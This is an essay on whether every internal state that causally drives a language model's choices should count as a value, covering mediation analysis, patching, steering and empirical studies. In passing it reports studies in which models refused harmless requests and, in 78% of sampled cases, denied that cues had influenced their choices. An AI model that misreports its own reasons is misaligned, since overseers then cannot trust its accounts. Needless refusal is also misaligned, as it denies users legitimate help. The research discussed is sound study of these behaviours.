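# Does everything that causes an AI model's choices count as one of its values?

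## What is the causal criterion for values, and why would anyone adopt it?

A value is a standing state that favours some outcomes or ways of acting and leads to choices made for their sake. People have values in this sense, but it is disputed whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, do too. These models do make choices. They accept some requests and decline others, recommend one product over another and, when they run as agents, book and buy things on a user's behalf. Someone who knew what a model valued could predict its behaviour in untested situations.

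The causal criterion is a proposal to identify a model's values with the internal representations that cause its choices. Habits, formatting conventions, shortcuts and factual beliefs also cause choices, so the criterion may overgenerate by counting some things as values when they aren't.

### Reading a network and interfering with it

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers at one place in the stack, as the model processes a text, are the model's activity there. A representation is a pattern in this activity that carries information that later processing uses. It can be in a single unit, in an attention head (a component that moves information between words), or along a direction (a weighted combination of many units).

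A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity off the network's activity, such as whether a sentence is true. Probing doesn't change the activity, but steering and activation patching do. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activity, at a chosen strength, while the model runs and observes how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a second text, copies its activity at one place, and pastes it in at the same place while the model processes the original text. If the output moves towards the answer that belongs to the second text, the pasted activity carried something on which that answer depends.

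### How much of an effect passes through one state

Patching lets researchers measure causal mediation, in which an input affects a choice by changing an intermediate internal state. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this idea to language models from the study of medical treatments in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin. If the aspirin also affects the disease, it mediates part of the drug's effect.

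Let Y(x, m) be the model's leaning towards one option when it receives input x and the internal state M has the value m. Let M(x) be the value that M takes by itself on input x, so that an ordinary run gives Y(x, M(x)). For a second input x′ there are three quantities:

- Total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Natural direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

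*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the total, indirect and direct effects through swaps of activity. The total effect comes from changing the whole input from x to x′. The indirect effect comes from keeping the input at x and giving only the mediator the value it would have had under x′, which is what patching does. The direct effect comes from changing the input to x′ while the mediator keeps its value under x.

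Vig and colleagues used the method to trace a gender stereotype. In their example, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in the ratio, is about 92.6. To find indirect effects, they kept the original word but gave selected neurons the activity they would have had with the other word. They treated attention heads similarly, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and found that changing 10 heads in GPT2-small matched the effect of changing all 144.

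Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that they are guaranteed to do so only in linear models, and neural networks are not linear. Vig and colleagues found that the effects did approximately add up in their case, and called this surprising.

### The criterion and its two claims

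In these terms, a representation M is one of a network's values if and only if, for some inputs x and x′ of the kind the network ordinarily receives, the natural indirect effect on its choice through M differs from zero. A working version would ask for an effect above some threshold, over many pairs of inputs, so as not to count noise. The "if and only if" joins two claims that need separate defences:

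- **Necessity:** if a state is one of the network's values, it mediates at least some of the network's choices.
- **Sufficiency:** if a representation mediates the network's choices, it is one of the network's values.

Only the sufficiency claim can count something as a value when it isn't one. The necessity claim only rules candidates out, so its risk is missing a real value. This can happen if the test inputs never activate the value, or if the network encodes it in several places and patching one of them changes little.

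Under the sufficiency claim, a great many things in a network would qualify as values. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, treats the network's whole computation as a causal graph in which every component between input and output can count as a mediator. It is therefore close to normal for a working part to mediate something. The stereotype about nurses also passes the test, though hardly anyone would call it one of GPT-2's values.

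### The case for looking at causes

Asking a model about its values, the obvious alternative to the causal criterion, can mislead. The model's statements may be insincere, or they may be phrases that training rewarded, with no connection to how it chooses. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found a gap between what a model says and what it chooses. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o between outcomes implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, yet the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's when asked outright.

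Their method shows how far one can get with choices alone. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had each model answer "A" or "B". Each pair went to the model ten times in each order. They then gave every outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a spread σ(o), and adjusted these numbers until the following formula reproduced the choices as well as possible:

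P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If x's utility is one unit higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1 and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. Fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random.

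So GPT-4o's choices have a stable order. This is a substantial finding, but the utility scale's fit doesn't show what produces the order. A program that always picked the outcome with the longer description would never make circular choices, and a utility scale would fit its choices almost perfectly. Swapping the order of the options wouldn't change what it picked, because each description would stay the same length. The scale would look like a value system even though description length alone caused the choices.

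When GPT-4o was offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. Its answer depended on the outcome only when the sum was raised to $10,000 or lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed "A" as how the model expresses indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders improves the fit. That interpretation may well be right, but the letter still determined those individual answers, and averaging removes its effect from the utility scale.

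Probes seem to get closer to the cause. Mazeika and colleagues trained them to predict the utilities from internal activity. The probes performed near chance in a small Llama model and much better in larger models. But a probe can read information that the network never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. Probes recovered the count very well from certain positions in the final layer, but patching those positions did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a probe that classifies statements as true or false. The features closest to the probe's direction were poor guides to behaviour. Choosing features by their activity as well as their closeness flipped behaviour nearly three times as often.

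The causal criterion is appealing because a value is supposed to explain choices, and a state that makes no difference to any choice can't explain one. Causes also matter for prediction. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. A refusal that depends on a concept of toxicity is much more likely to carry over safely to new cases than one that depends on the mention of a demographic group.

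These arguments all support the necessity claim. They give reasons to distrust evidence without a causal link, but none of them implies that a causal link is enough. The sufficiency claim is attractive for a different reason. If it were true, a researcher could get a list of values by running the patches, whereas a necessary condition alone would only shorten the list of candidates.

### Driving a choice when pushed, and driving it in ordinary use

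Steering and patching both provide causal evidence, but of different kinds. Steering tests whether intervening along a direction can change a choice. Patching tests the indirect effect, which concerns what a state does at activation values the network reaches without intervention, since M(x′) comes from an actual run. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports near-complete control over choices between tasks by steering with a direction fitted to utilities. Even a result that strong does not by itself establish how much of the input's effect on the choice passes through that direction without steering.

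Information that can be read from a model's activity can have little effect on its choices. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. It picked 3 every time. When the prompt attached a numerical rating of pain to option 3, it never picked 3 in 498 valid answers. A probe perfectly separated prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure, starting in the earliest layers, though a classifier that only counted words also did fairly well. Bianco and Shiller then intervened on the layer-15 activity at the end of the prompt and measured the gap between the model's scores for "2" and "3", normally 1.25. Steering along the pain–pleasure direction had almost no effect at small strengths. At a strength of 200 it raised the gap by 0.94, compared with almost 50 for a direction built to raise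 "2" over "3". Patching in the average activity for pain or for pleasure changed nothing, and deleting the direction lowered the gap by 0.125.

Steering with this direction changes the model's choice, but a mediation test at the same site found little effect. That null result is tentative, because the patches were averages instead of activity from closely matched prompts, and because the information may be spread over many components. Patching all the attention heads one layer earlier produced a small difference of 0.19 between pain and pleasure. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across 14 models. A direction for the category "moral" carried only a little of the models' moral judgment, but adding it lowered their evaluations of both moral and non-moral material.

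Patching can also mislead when researchers train a direction to patch instead of copying the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a direction can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine why patching a trained part of a state often changes the output more than patching the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about -2. Most of the excess came from training objectives that reward large effects, so a larger effect is not better evidence that the network itself works that way, and the effect of copying the whole state is a sounder reference.

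### One booking, five causes

Suppose all this care has been taken, and an invented travel-booking assistant must choose between two flights. Flight A is direct and costs €240, while Flight B has one stop and costs €170. The user has written that money is tight. The search page lists A first, and there is a notice that A will leave two hours late. The assistant prefers to answer in one line, which suits a direct flight.

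The leaning is the log odds of A over B, so zero means an even chance and a positive number means A is more likely. The contributions of five internal states add up to 0.4, which gives A a 60% chance. In each row of the table, we patch one state with its value from a second input and leave the other four unchanged.

| Internal state | Ordinary pull | Second input | Pull after the patch | Indirect effect | Chance of A |
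|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the user's budget | −1.2 | An employer is paying | 0 | +1.2 | 83% |
| A's place in the list | +0.5 | A stands second | −0.5 | −1.0 | 35% |
| Preferred answer format | +0.4 | The user asks for a full table | 0 | −0.4 | 50% |
| Cached rule "pick direct flights" | +1.5 | A has a stop too | 0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Belief that A is delayed | −0.8 | No delay notice | 0 | +0.8 | 77% |

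In the budget row, the assistant processes the message about the employer, and the researcher copies the resulting budget state into the original run, which raises the leaning from 0.4 to 1.6. Changing the message itself might have a larger effect. If mentioning an employer also suggests that the traveller is in a hurry, and this adds 0.3 by another route, the total effect is 1.5, of which 1.2 is indirect (through the budget state) and 0.3 is direct. The two parts sum exactly only because the pulls in this example are additive. Patching also separates states that an ordinary change of input would move together. Giving flight A a stop would switch off the cached rule and also spoil the one-line answer, whereas the patch changes only the rule.

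All five states pass the test at levels the assistant reaches in ordinary use, so excessive steering does not explain the result. Yet only the concern for the budget looks much like a value. The delay belief is about the facts, and a place in a list is not even a fact about the flight. Raising the threshold would not isolate the budget concern, because any threshold low enough to keep it, at 1.2, also keeps the cached rule, at 1.5.

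A defender of the sufficiency claim could accept the result and say that the assistant values first places in lists, but then values would lose the predictive use that made them worth finding. Someone who believed the assistant had this value would expect it to move a favoured flight up the list if it could, and the example gives no reason to expect that.

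## Which states drive choices without being values?

The booking assistant is fictional, but real models' choices have causes much like its list position and cached rule. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change something in the prompt and record what the model picks. Such a change can only affect the choice through the model's internal activity, so an effect implies an internal cause but doesn't show where it is. The cause could be one compact state or a slight influence spread over thousands of units.

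### Answer words and positions

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action may be endorsing the action, but it may also be biased towards the word "yes" or towards whichever answer the prompt lists first. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these possibilities by putting twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran in 23 configurations that differed in how much they reasoned before answering, for a total of 1.35 million trials.

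The basic unit is a pair of questions that pose the same decision and differ in one feature, such as whether "yes" or "no" is the answer that endorses the action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then:

- Stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- Pull of the word: b = p₊ − p₋

Both quantities run from −1 to 1. A model that endorses the action 90% of the time in one wording and 70% in the other has a stance of 0.6 and a pull of 0.2 towards "yes".

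Swapping the printed order of the answers as well separates the pull towards a word from the pull towards a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, had the largest overall pull, at −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the answer printed last. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to measure any leaning towards the affirmative answer, whichever label stood for it. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such leaning. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a word pull of only −0.03 but a leaning of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, which persisted when other labels replaced the letters.

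These pulls have most effect where the model is close to undecided. Huang fitted the answers with this formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and θ is the model's stance, estimated separately from graded ratings. The pull m is in the same units as θ, and s sets how gradually the endorsement rate changes with θ. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the endorsement rates for the two wordings differ by 32 percentage points when θ is 0, but by only 6 when θ is 0.9.

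Huang's evidence is entirely behavioural and doesn't identify any internal state, but it suggests that the models have a stance separate from the pull. When they stated their decisions in free text, with no labels to choose between, those decisions correlated closely with the graded ratings (median 0.87).

### Defaults and suggestions

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that leaves the chooser free to take any of them. Cherep, Maes and Singh tested nudges in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), using a game in which an agent picks one of several baskets of hidden prizes. The agent can spend points to uncover what a basket holds before it picks. Some rounds have a default basket, some include a suggestion of which basket to pick, and some reduce the points needed to uncover information about one type of prize.

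*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) compares fourteen models with people. People took the default about 88% of the time, and several models did so 99 to 100% of the time. When the cheap information was about a prize that wasn't the best one to look at, people followed the cue in 57% of cases and most models in 83 to 100%. Models that reasoned at length behaved more like people but used much more compute.

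Some of this compliance is sensible. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the default was the basket with the most prizes in total, and that accepting it avoided the points deducted for looking. GPT-4o Mini earned about 143 points without the nudge and about 180 with it. A model aiming only for points could have accepted the default for that reason. Late suggestions are harder to explain this way. In those trials, an extra basket appeared after the model had picked one, and models switched to it even when it was worse, although they may not have had enough information to tell, since most cells were still covered.

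Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested a cleaner case, in which the cue carried no useful information. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal worth. Anyone who likes money would make that choice, so it gives no reason to think that people like Tenits better. The models still favoured the currency that people had picked.

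A cue can push a model's choice in the opposite direction from the one it suggests. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues to forced choices, such as a remark that the user would be happy if the model favoured one group. On average, choice rates moved by 12 to 18 percentage points. In choices about which group of people to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. When the researchers followed up on a sample of these reversals, in 78% of cases the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them.

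These experiments show that the cues affect the model's choices, but none identifies what inside the model mediates that effect. Blandfort and colleagues' follow-up gives a further reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it chose.

### Irrelevant emotional material

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant and had no bearing on the moral question that followed. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell. The prompt then moved to a later scene, such as a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured how much of the two actions' combined probability went to the one that keeps a common moral rule.

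In clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama-3.2-3B, the most affected model. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered it in that model, so part of the drop may come from placing any unrelated text before the question. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by little more than 10 points even in the most affected model.

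The effect may also depend on model size. Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant change in how it judged other people's conduct, although unpleasant texts made it somewhat less likely to follow the rule in the clear-cut choices. An unpleasant text sets off something inside the model that affects its moral choices, but Shaw and colleagues measured only behaviour and did not look for it in the network.

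### Confidence under the name of value

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found, and intervened on, a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is working. In reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, "value" means the reward a system can expect from its present position onwards, and the paper uses the word in that sense.

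To find the direction, they had another model write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They ran the conversations through Qwen, took a paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, and subtracted the average activity before the dash from the average activity after it. The resulting direction also separated "before" from "after" for rules that weren't used to find it.

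Steering Qwen upwards along this direction on competition mathematics made it more likely to say that its answer would be correct and less likely to stop and change course. Steering downwards had the opposite effects. On programming problems, upward steering produced shorter code with fewer comments. Only the steering results are causal evidence, but when Qwen was not steered, activity along the direction fell sharply just before the model changed course, as one would expect if Qwen uses the direction.

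So the state affects whether Qwen carries on or turns back, but it concerns expected success. Jiang and colleagues tested this by steering on an option's name in the user's list. Qwen picked the option about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when they steered either way along the state's direction. Steering with a different direction, which contrasts paragraphs written just after the player's first approval with those written just before it, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that this second direction represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to win approval.

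Among prompts that people had sent to chatbots, requests to extract a figure from a text in a fixed format scored near the top of the value axis. A question about whether Taiwan is part of China and a request for a paragraph about Strathaven, a town in Scotland, scored near the bottom. Low confidence in open-ended or politically delicate tasks explains this pattern better than the idea that Qwen values data extraction and dislikes Strathaven.

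The axis does have some connection to preferences. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. When that word appeared in the model's own answer, the share of trials in which it scored highest on the axis rose from 21% to 36.2%. They propose using the axis as evidence about a model's goals. That seems reasonable, since whether an approach is working depends on its goal, but the evidence would be indirect.

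### Registering harm and refusing

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to test whether a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse. They recorded activity in three open models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, at the last word of the user's request and again at the end of the input, after the markers that close the user's turn.

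The researchers compared the model's internal activity at two places, the last word of the request and the end of the input. At each place, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled more, where a mistake was accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. At the last word of the request, the mistakes mostly resembled other requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the end of the input, requests clustered by whether the model refused them.

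This finding concerns what the model represents, not how much either state contributes to the answer. Still, it shows how easily a search for the causes of a model's choices could attribute the wrong value to it. Suppose a researcher finds the state that triggers refusals and calls it the model's concern about harm. That state may also be present when the model wrongly refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a bedroom, even though it represents the request as harmless.

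### Could these be trivial values?

The defender who said the booking assistant values first places could say the same kind of thing about all of these cases and call them trivial values. People have petty preferences for aisle seats or blue pens, and nobody requires a value to be important. The working sense of "value" gives this reply some support, because it covers ways of acting as well as outcomes, and taking the first option is a way of acting.

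If a model values first place, its preference should at least keep the same direction when the answer labels change. Both Gemini models in Huang's study leaned towards the first-printed answer in yes-or-no questions, but in one of them the lean reversed when the labels were neutral. Someone defending the claim could say that this model values first place only when the options are "yes" and "no". Each such exception makes the claim fit the results only by turning it into a restatement of the recorded answers.

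These supposed values can also be strong. In Huang's fits, the pull of a word reached about 0.4 in some models, on the same scale from −1 to 1 that measures their moral stance. A preference for the word "no" could therefore offset a moderately firm view about whether to sacrifice one person for several, which would make it a major value if it were one at all. The pull also tends to weaken when a model reasons first. Sonnet 4.5's overall pull moved 0.70 towards zero. Someone who counts the pull as a value could answer that reasoning brings weightier values into play. That may be so, but the pull would weaken in the same way if it were a mistake.

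The reply is more plausible for GPT-5.6-Luna. Its leaning towards the affirmative answer survived every change of labels, and fell from 0.42 to 0.22 with more reasoning. This leaning might be a taste for agreement or a reflex left by training. Similarly, someone could explain the choices that went against Blandfort and colleagues' cues as a dislike of being pushed. I would not rule that out for GPT-5.2. When it answered without reasoning, 75% of the cues' significant effects on its choices about whom to save went against the cue.

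The reply doesn't fit confidence well. If Qwen valued whatever scores high on the value axis, raising an option's score should have made Qwen pick it more often, but it didn't.

A comparison with people also counts against the reply. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells, such as that of cinnamon rolls, made people more helpful. Psychologists take this as evidence that circumstances influence moral behaviour, and they don't conclude that the participants valued cinnamon. If every influence on a choice counted as a value, saying that a person's values explain their choice would mean only that something caused it.

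### A stricter causal test

The other reply keeps the causal approach but requires a better kind of cause. Stephen Yablo, in *Mental Causation* (1992), describes a pigeon trained to peck at red things. If the pigeon pecks at something scarlet, the cause is not best described as the thing's being scarlet, which is too narrow because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, or as its being coloured, which is too broad because the pigeon would have ignored green. Being red is proportionate to the effect. James Woodward, in *Causation in Biology* (2010), adds specificity and stability. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of what one hears, since different settings bring in different stations, whereas the power switch only turns the sound on or off. A causal relation is stable if it continues to hold as background conditions change.

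For a network, let Δ(m, m′, c) be the change in the model's leaning when an internal state moves from setting m to setting m′ in context c. The stricter test has three conditions:

- **Specificity:** different settings m′ lead to different choices in an orderly way.
- **Proportionality:** the state draws no distinctions for which Δ is zero, and misses none for which Δ is not.
- **Stability:** Δ keeps its sign and rough size across many contexts.

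These conditions rule out many states that drive choices. A component whose failure turns every answer into gibberish fails specificity, like the radio's power switch. The position pull fails stability because it reverses when the labels change. The table applies the conditions to the cases above. Where nobody has located a state, the entries are guesses, based on behaviour, about whether the underlying cause would meet the conditions.

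| Cause of choice | Internal state found? | Specific and proportionate? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of a word or position | No | Probably, within one format | Poorly: it varies with labels and reasoning |
| GPT-5.6-Luna's leaning towards the affirmative | No | Probably | Fairly: it survives changes of labels |
| Taking the default | No | Probably | Within one game, for several models |
| Unpleasant material | No | Unlikely: it affects many kinds of judgement | Partly: it weakens in some models and longer cases |
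| Qwen's confidence | Yes, with steering | For carrying on or turning back | Yes, in mathematics and programming |
| Refusal state | Yes, by clustering | For refusing or accepting | Probably, across kinds of harm |

Qwen's confidence, its estimate of whether it will succeed, is the clearest example of a state that drives a choice without being a value. When the model can either carry on or turn back, increasing its confidence makes it persist and decreasing it makes it reconsider. This effect holds over a range of intervention strengths and in more than one domain.

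The refusal state raises another difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction differs between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction varies less. If both states contribute to the answer, proportionality favours the refusal state, because the kind of harm makes no difference to a plain yes or no. More generally, the closer a state is to the output, the better it will match the choice. In Bianco and Shiller's number game, the direction that shifted the answer most was the one built to raise "2" over "3". Such a direction is specific, ignores irrelevant detail and should work in almost any context, but it represents only the answer, not any reason for choosing it.

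The stricter test may also reject real values. Concern for a user's safety might affect choices only where there is danger, and so seem unstable across ordinary requests. Someone's honesty affects what they say, what they leave out and which jobs they turn down, so it is not closely tied to one kind of choice. Loosening the conditions would include these values again, but also some of the states the test was meant to exclude.

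### Effects that the intervention creates

Both versions of the test also require an intervention we can trust. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues described one way an intervention can mislead. Suppose, for example, that part of a network's activity has two coordinates. The first, u, records which option comes first in the list, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, v, stays at 0 in every ordinary run, but changing it would change the choice.

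The original run has (u, v) = (0, 0), and a second run with the options swapped has (1, 0). A researcher patches the original run along the diagonal between the two coordinates, copying only the part of the difference between the runs that lies in that direction. That part is (½, ½), so v rises to ½, a level it reached in neither run, and the choice changes. The choice changes because the patch activated a dormant pathway, but the diagonal appears to carry list position to the choice. Copying both coordinates would have given (1, 0) and left the choice unchanged.

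Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed how much this matters, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive, and that the practical examples were artefacts of the training and evaluation methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz's later finding that training for large effects produces most of the excess is consistent with the second argument. The worry is therefore most serious for directions that researchers train to change the output. Jiang and colleagues' axis is less likely to have this problem because it is a plain difference between averages, although strong steering can still push a network outside its usual range.

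A more general problem is how to translate a network's activity into meaning. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers choose a mapping from its activity to the algorithm's variables, swap the value of a variable, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task at all.

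With a flexible enough mapping, one could find both a concern for honesty and a rule for picking the first option in the same network, and both would pass the intervention test. Allowing only simple mappings, such as single directions, prevents this. But that restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information in a simple form, and an intervention that relies on this assumption can't also confirm it.

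### A habit that passes

Even with better interventions, the stricter test would count a sufficiently general habit as a value. For example, an agent might have a state that records which option a page marks as the default, and always take the recorded option. Changing the record from basket 2 to basket 5 makes the agent take basket 5, so the state is specific. The record leaves out the label's colour and wording, which make no difference to the choice, so it is proportionate. It has the same effect for baskets, train tickets and privacy settings, so it is stable. Every page with a default normally sets the record, so no dormant pathway is involved.

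An agent that cared about low prices might have a state that records the cheapest option, and the same interventions would give the same results. But the two agents could differ in what would make them stop choosing as they do. If every ticket were fully refunded, the agent that cared about prices would have no further reason to choose the lowest listed fare, while the other would keep taking the default.

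## How can a value be told apart from a belief or description that drives the same choice?

Values are harder to separate from beliefs than from a reflex for taking the default, because every choice made to achieve an outcome also depends on beliefs about how to achieve it. Someone who takes an umbrella wants to stay dry and expects rain, and would leave it at home if either the desire or the expectation were missing. Requiring a value to be a specific and stable cause of the choice doesn't rule out the belief, because the expectation of rain is also a specific and stable cause.

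### Twice as likely or twice as bad

Suppose an invented assistant is arranging a journey to an appointment. The traveller's rail pass covers the train, while a taxi costs €25. One internal state puts the chance that the train will make the traveller miss the appointment at p = 0.2. Another treats missing it as a loss of w = €100. The assistant's leaning towards the taxi is the expected loss from taking the train, minus the fare:

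Leaning = p × w − 25 = 0.2 × 100 − 25 = −5

The leaning is negative, so the assistant picks the train. If a researcher patches in a belief state of p = 0.4, the leaning rises to 0.4 × 100 − 25 = 15 and the assistant picks the taxi. Patching in w = 200 instead also gives 0.2 × 200 − 25 = 15. Both states have an indirect effect of 20 on the choice, so the researcher can't tell from that number which state concerns the train and which concerns the importance of the appointment.

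Two further measurements separate them. The researcher asks the assistant how likely the train is to make the traveller miss the appointment. The researcher also has the assistant choose whether to pay €15 for early hotel checkout, which would remove a separate 10% risk of missing the same appointment.

| State that the researcher doubles | Leaning towards the taxi | Stated chance of missing the appointment by train | Leaning towards early checkout |
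|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 20% | −5 |
| Belief about the train (p) | +15 | 40% | −5 |
| Worth of the appointment (w) | +15 | 20% | +5 |
| Expected loss from the train (p × w) | +15 | 20% | −5 |

Changing the belief should affect whatever the assistant does with that fact, such as answering the question or warning a colleague on the same train. Changing the value should affect other choices that put the appointment at risk, but not the assistant's factual answers. The last row shows a state that holds only their product. Doubling it changes only the taxi choice, so the state is an assessment of that one option rather than the belief or the value.

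The checkout choice is informative only if a missed appointment is equally bad whatever causes it. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice makes a similar assumption to derive both probabilities and utilities from someone's choices. If the assistant minded a missed appointment more when a train it had booked was the cause, doubling that concern would not change the checkout choice. We could then tell the concern apart from a belief about the train only by asking the factual question.

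The factual question is useful only if the model's answers and choices depend on the same belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether a single underlying belief state could predict a model's different outputs. Highly capable models were coherent enough for it to predict their behaviour well, though it was a doubtful way to view early language models. This gives some reason to expect that patching a real belief would change more than one kind of answer, although the evidence is about outputs and doesn't locate a belief inside the network.

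### Direction of fit

Philosophers call the difference behind these measurements direction of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list wouldn't fix it. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record because it is supposed to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world is supposed to match it.

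On the Humean account of motivation, named after David Hume, action requires both a belief and a desire. Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), explained direction of fit in terms of causes and effects. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire for it tends to last and to dispose the person to bring it about. This suggests a test that needs no modification. If the assistant reads that the train has run on time all year, p should fall and w should stay the same.

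Beliefs about what is good are hard to classify as either values or ordinary beliefs. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether believing that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 could motivate someone by itself. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines claims that language models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. Williams points out that a direction that seems to carry such a state might instead carry a desire, a belief about what is valuable, or a belief about how a character feels.

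### Good as opposed to cold

A network can represent an ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. Gilg and colleagues use this example to explain evaluative representations, which represent how favourable something is to the model in its current context. The distinction matters because descriptions can predict choices too. If a model usually prefers maths problems, a state that represents only "this is a maths problem" will predict many of its choices and may well cause them.

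They set three tests for an evaluative representation:

- **Prediction:** it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
- **Tracking:** its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
- **Control:** steering along it changes what the model chooses.

The researchers took 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with harmful acts. For many pairs of tasks, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B each chose which one to complete, and the researchers fitted a utility μ to every task. They used 4,000 tasks to train a probe, 1,000 to adjust it and 1,000 to test it.

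The probe never read activity from a choice between tasks. The model received one task by itself, and the researchers recorded its activity x at the end of the prompt. They then looked for weights w and a constant b that made this formula predict the utilities as well as possible:

μ̂ = wᵀx + b

The probe's weights define a direction in the network's activity, which the researchers call the preference vector. On tasks outside the training set, the probe's predicted utilities correlated with the fitted ones at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers trained the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the one left out, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe that had learned only which topics each model tends to choose should have done much worse.

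To further check whether description could explain the result, they trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a text into numbers representing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen, and fell further behind on new topics. The encoder isn't a purely descriptive baseline, though, because its probe learned from the same utilities, and text about harmful or pleasant things may carry information about how people evaluate them.

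### Changing the evaluation and keeping the task

The tracking test addresses description more directly. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and supplied an answer that carried out each request. They read the probe's score at the end of each answer and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one. For Gemma's default persona, the helpful assistant, the average difference was −4.52. When the prompt told Gemma to be a character who enjoys cruelty, the average difference was +1.15 for the same requests and answers.

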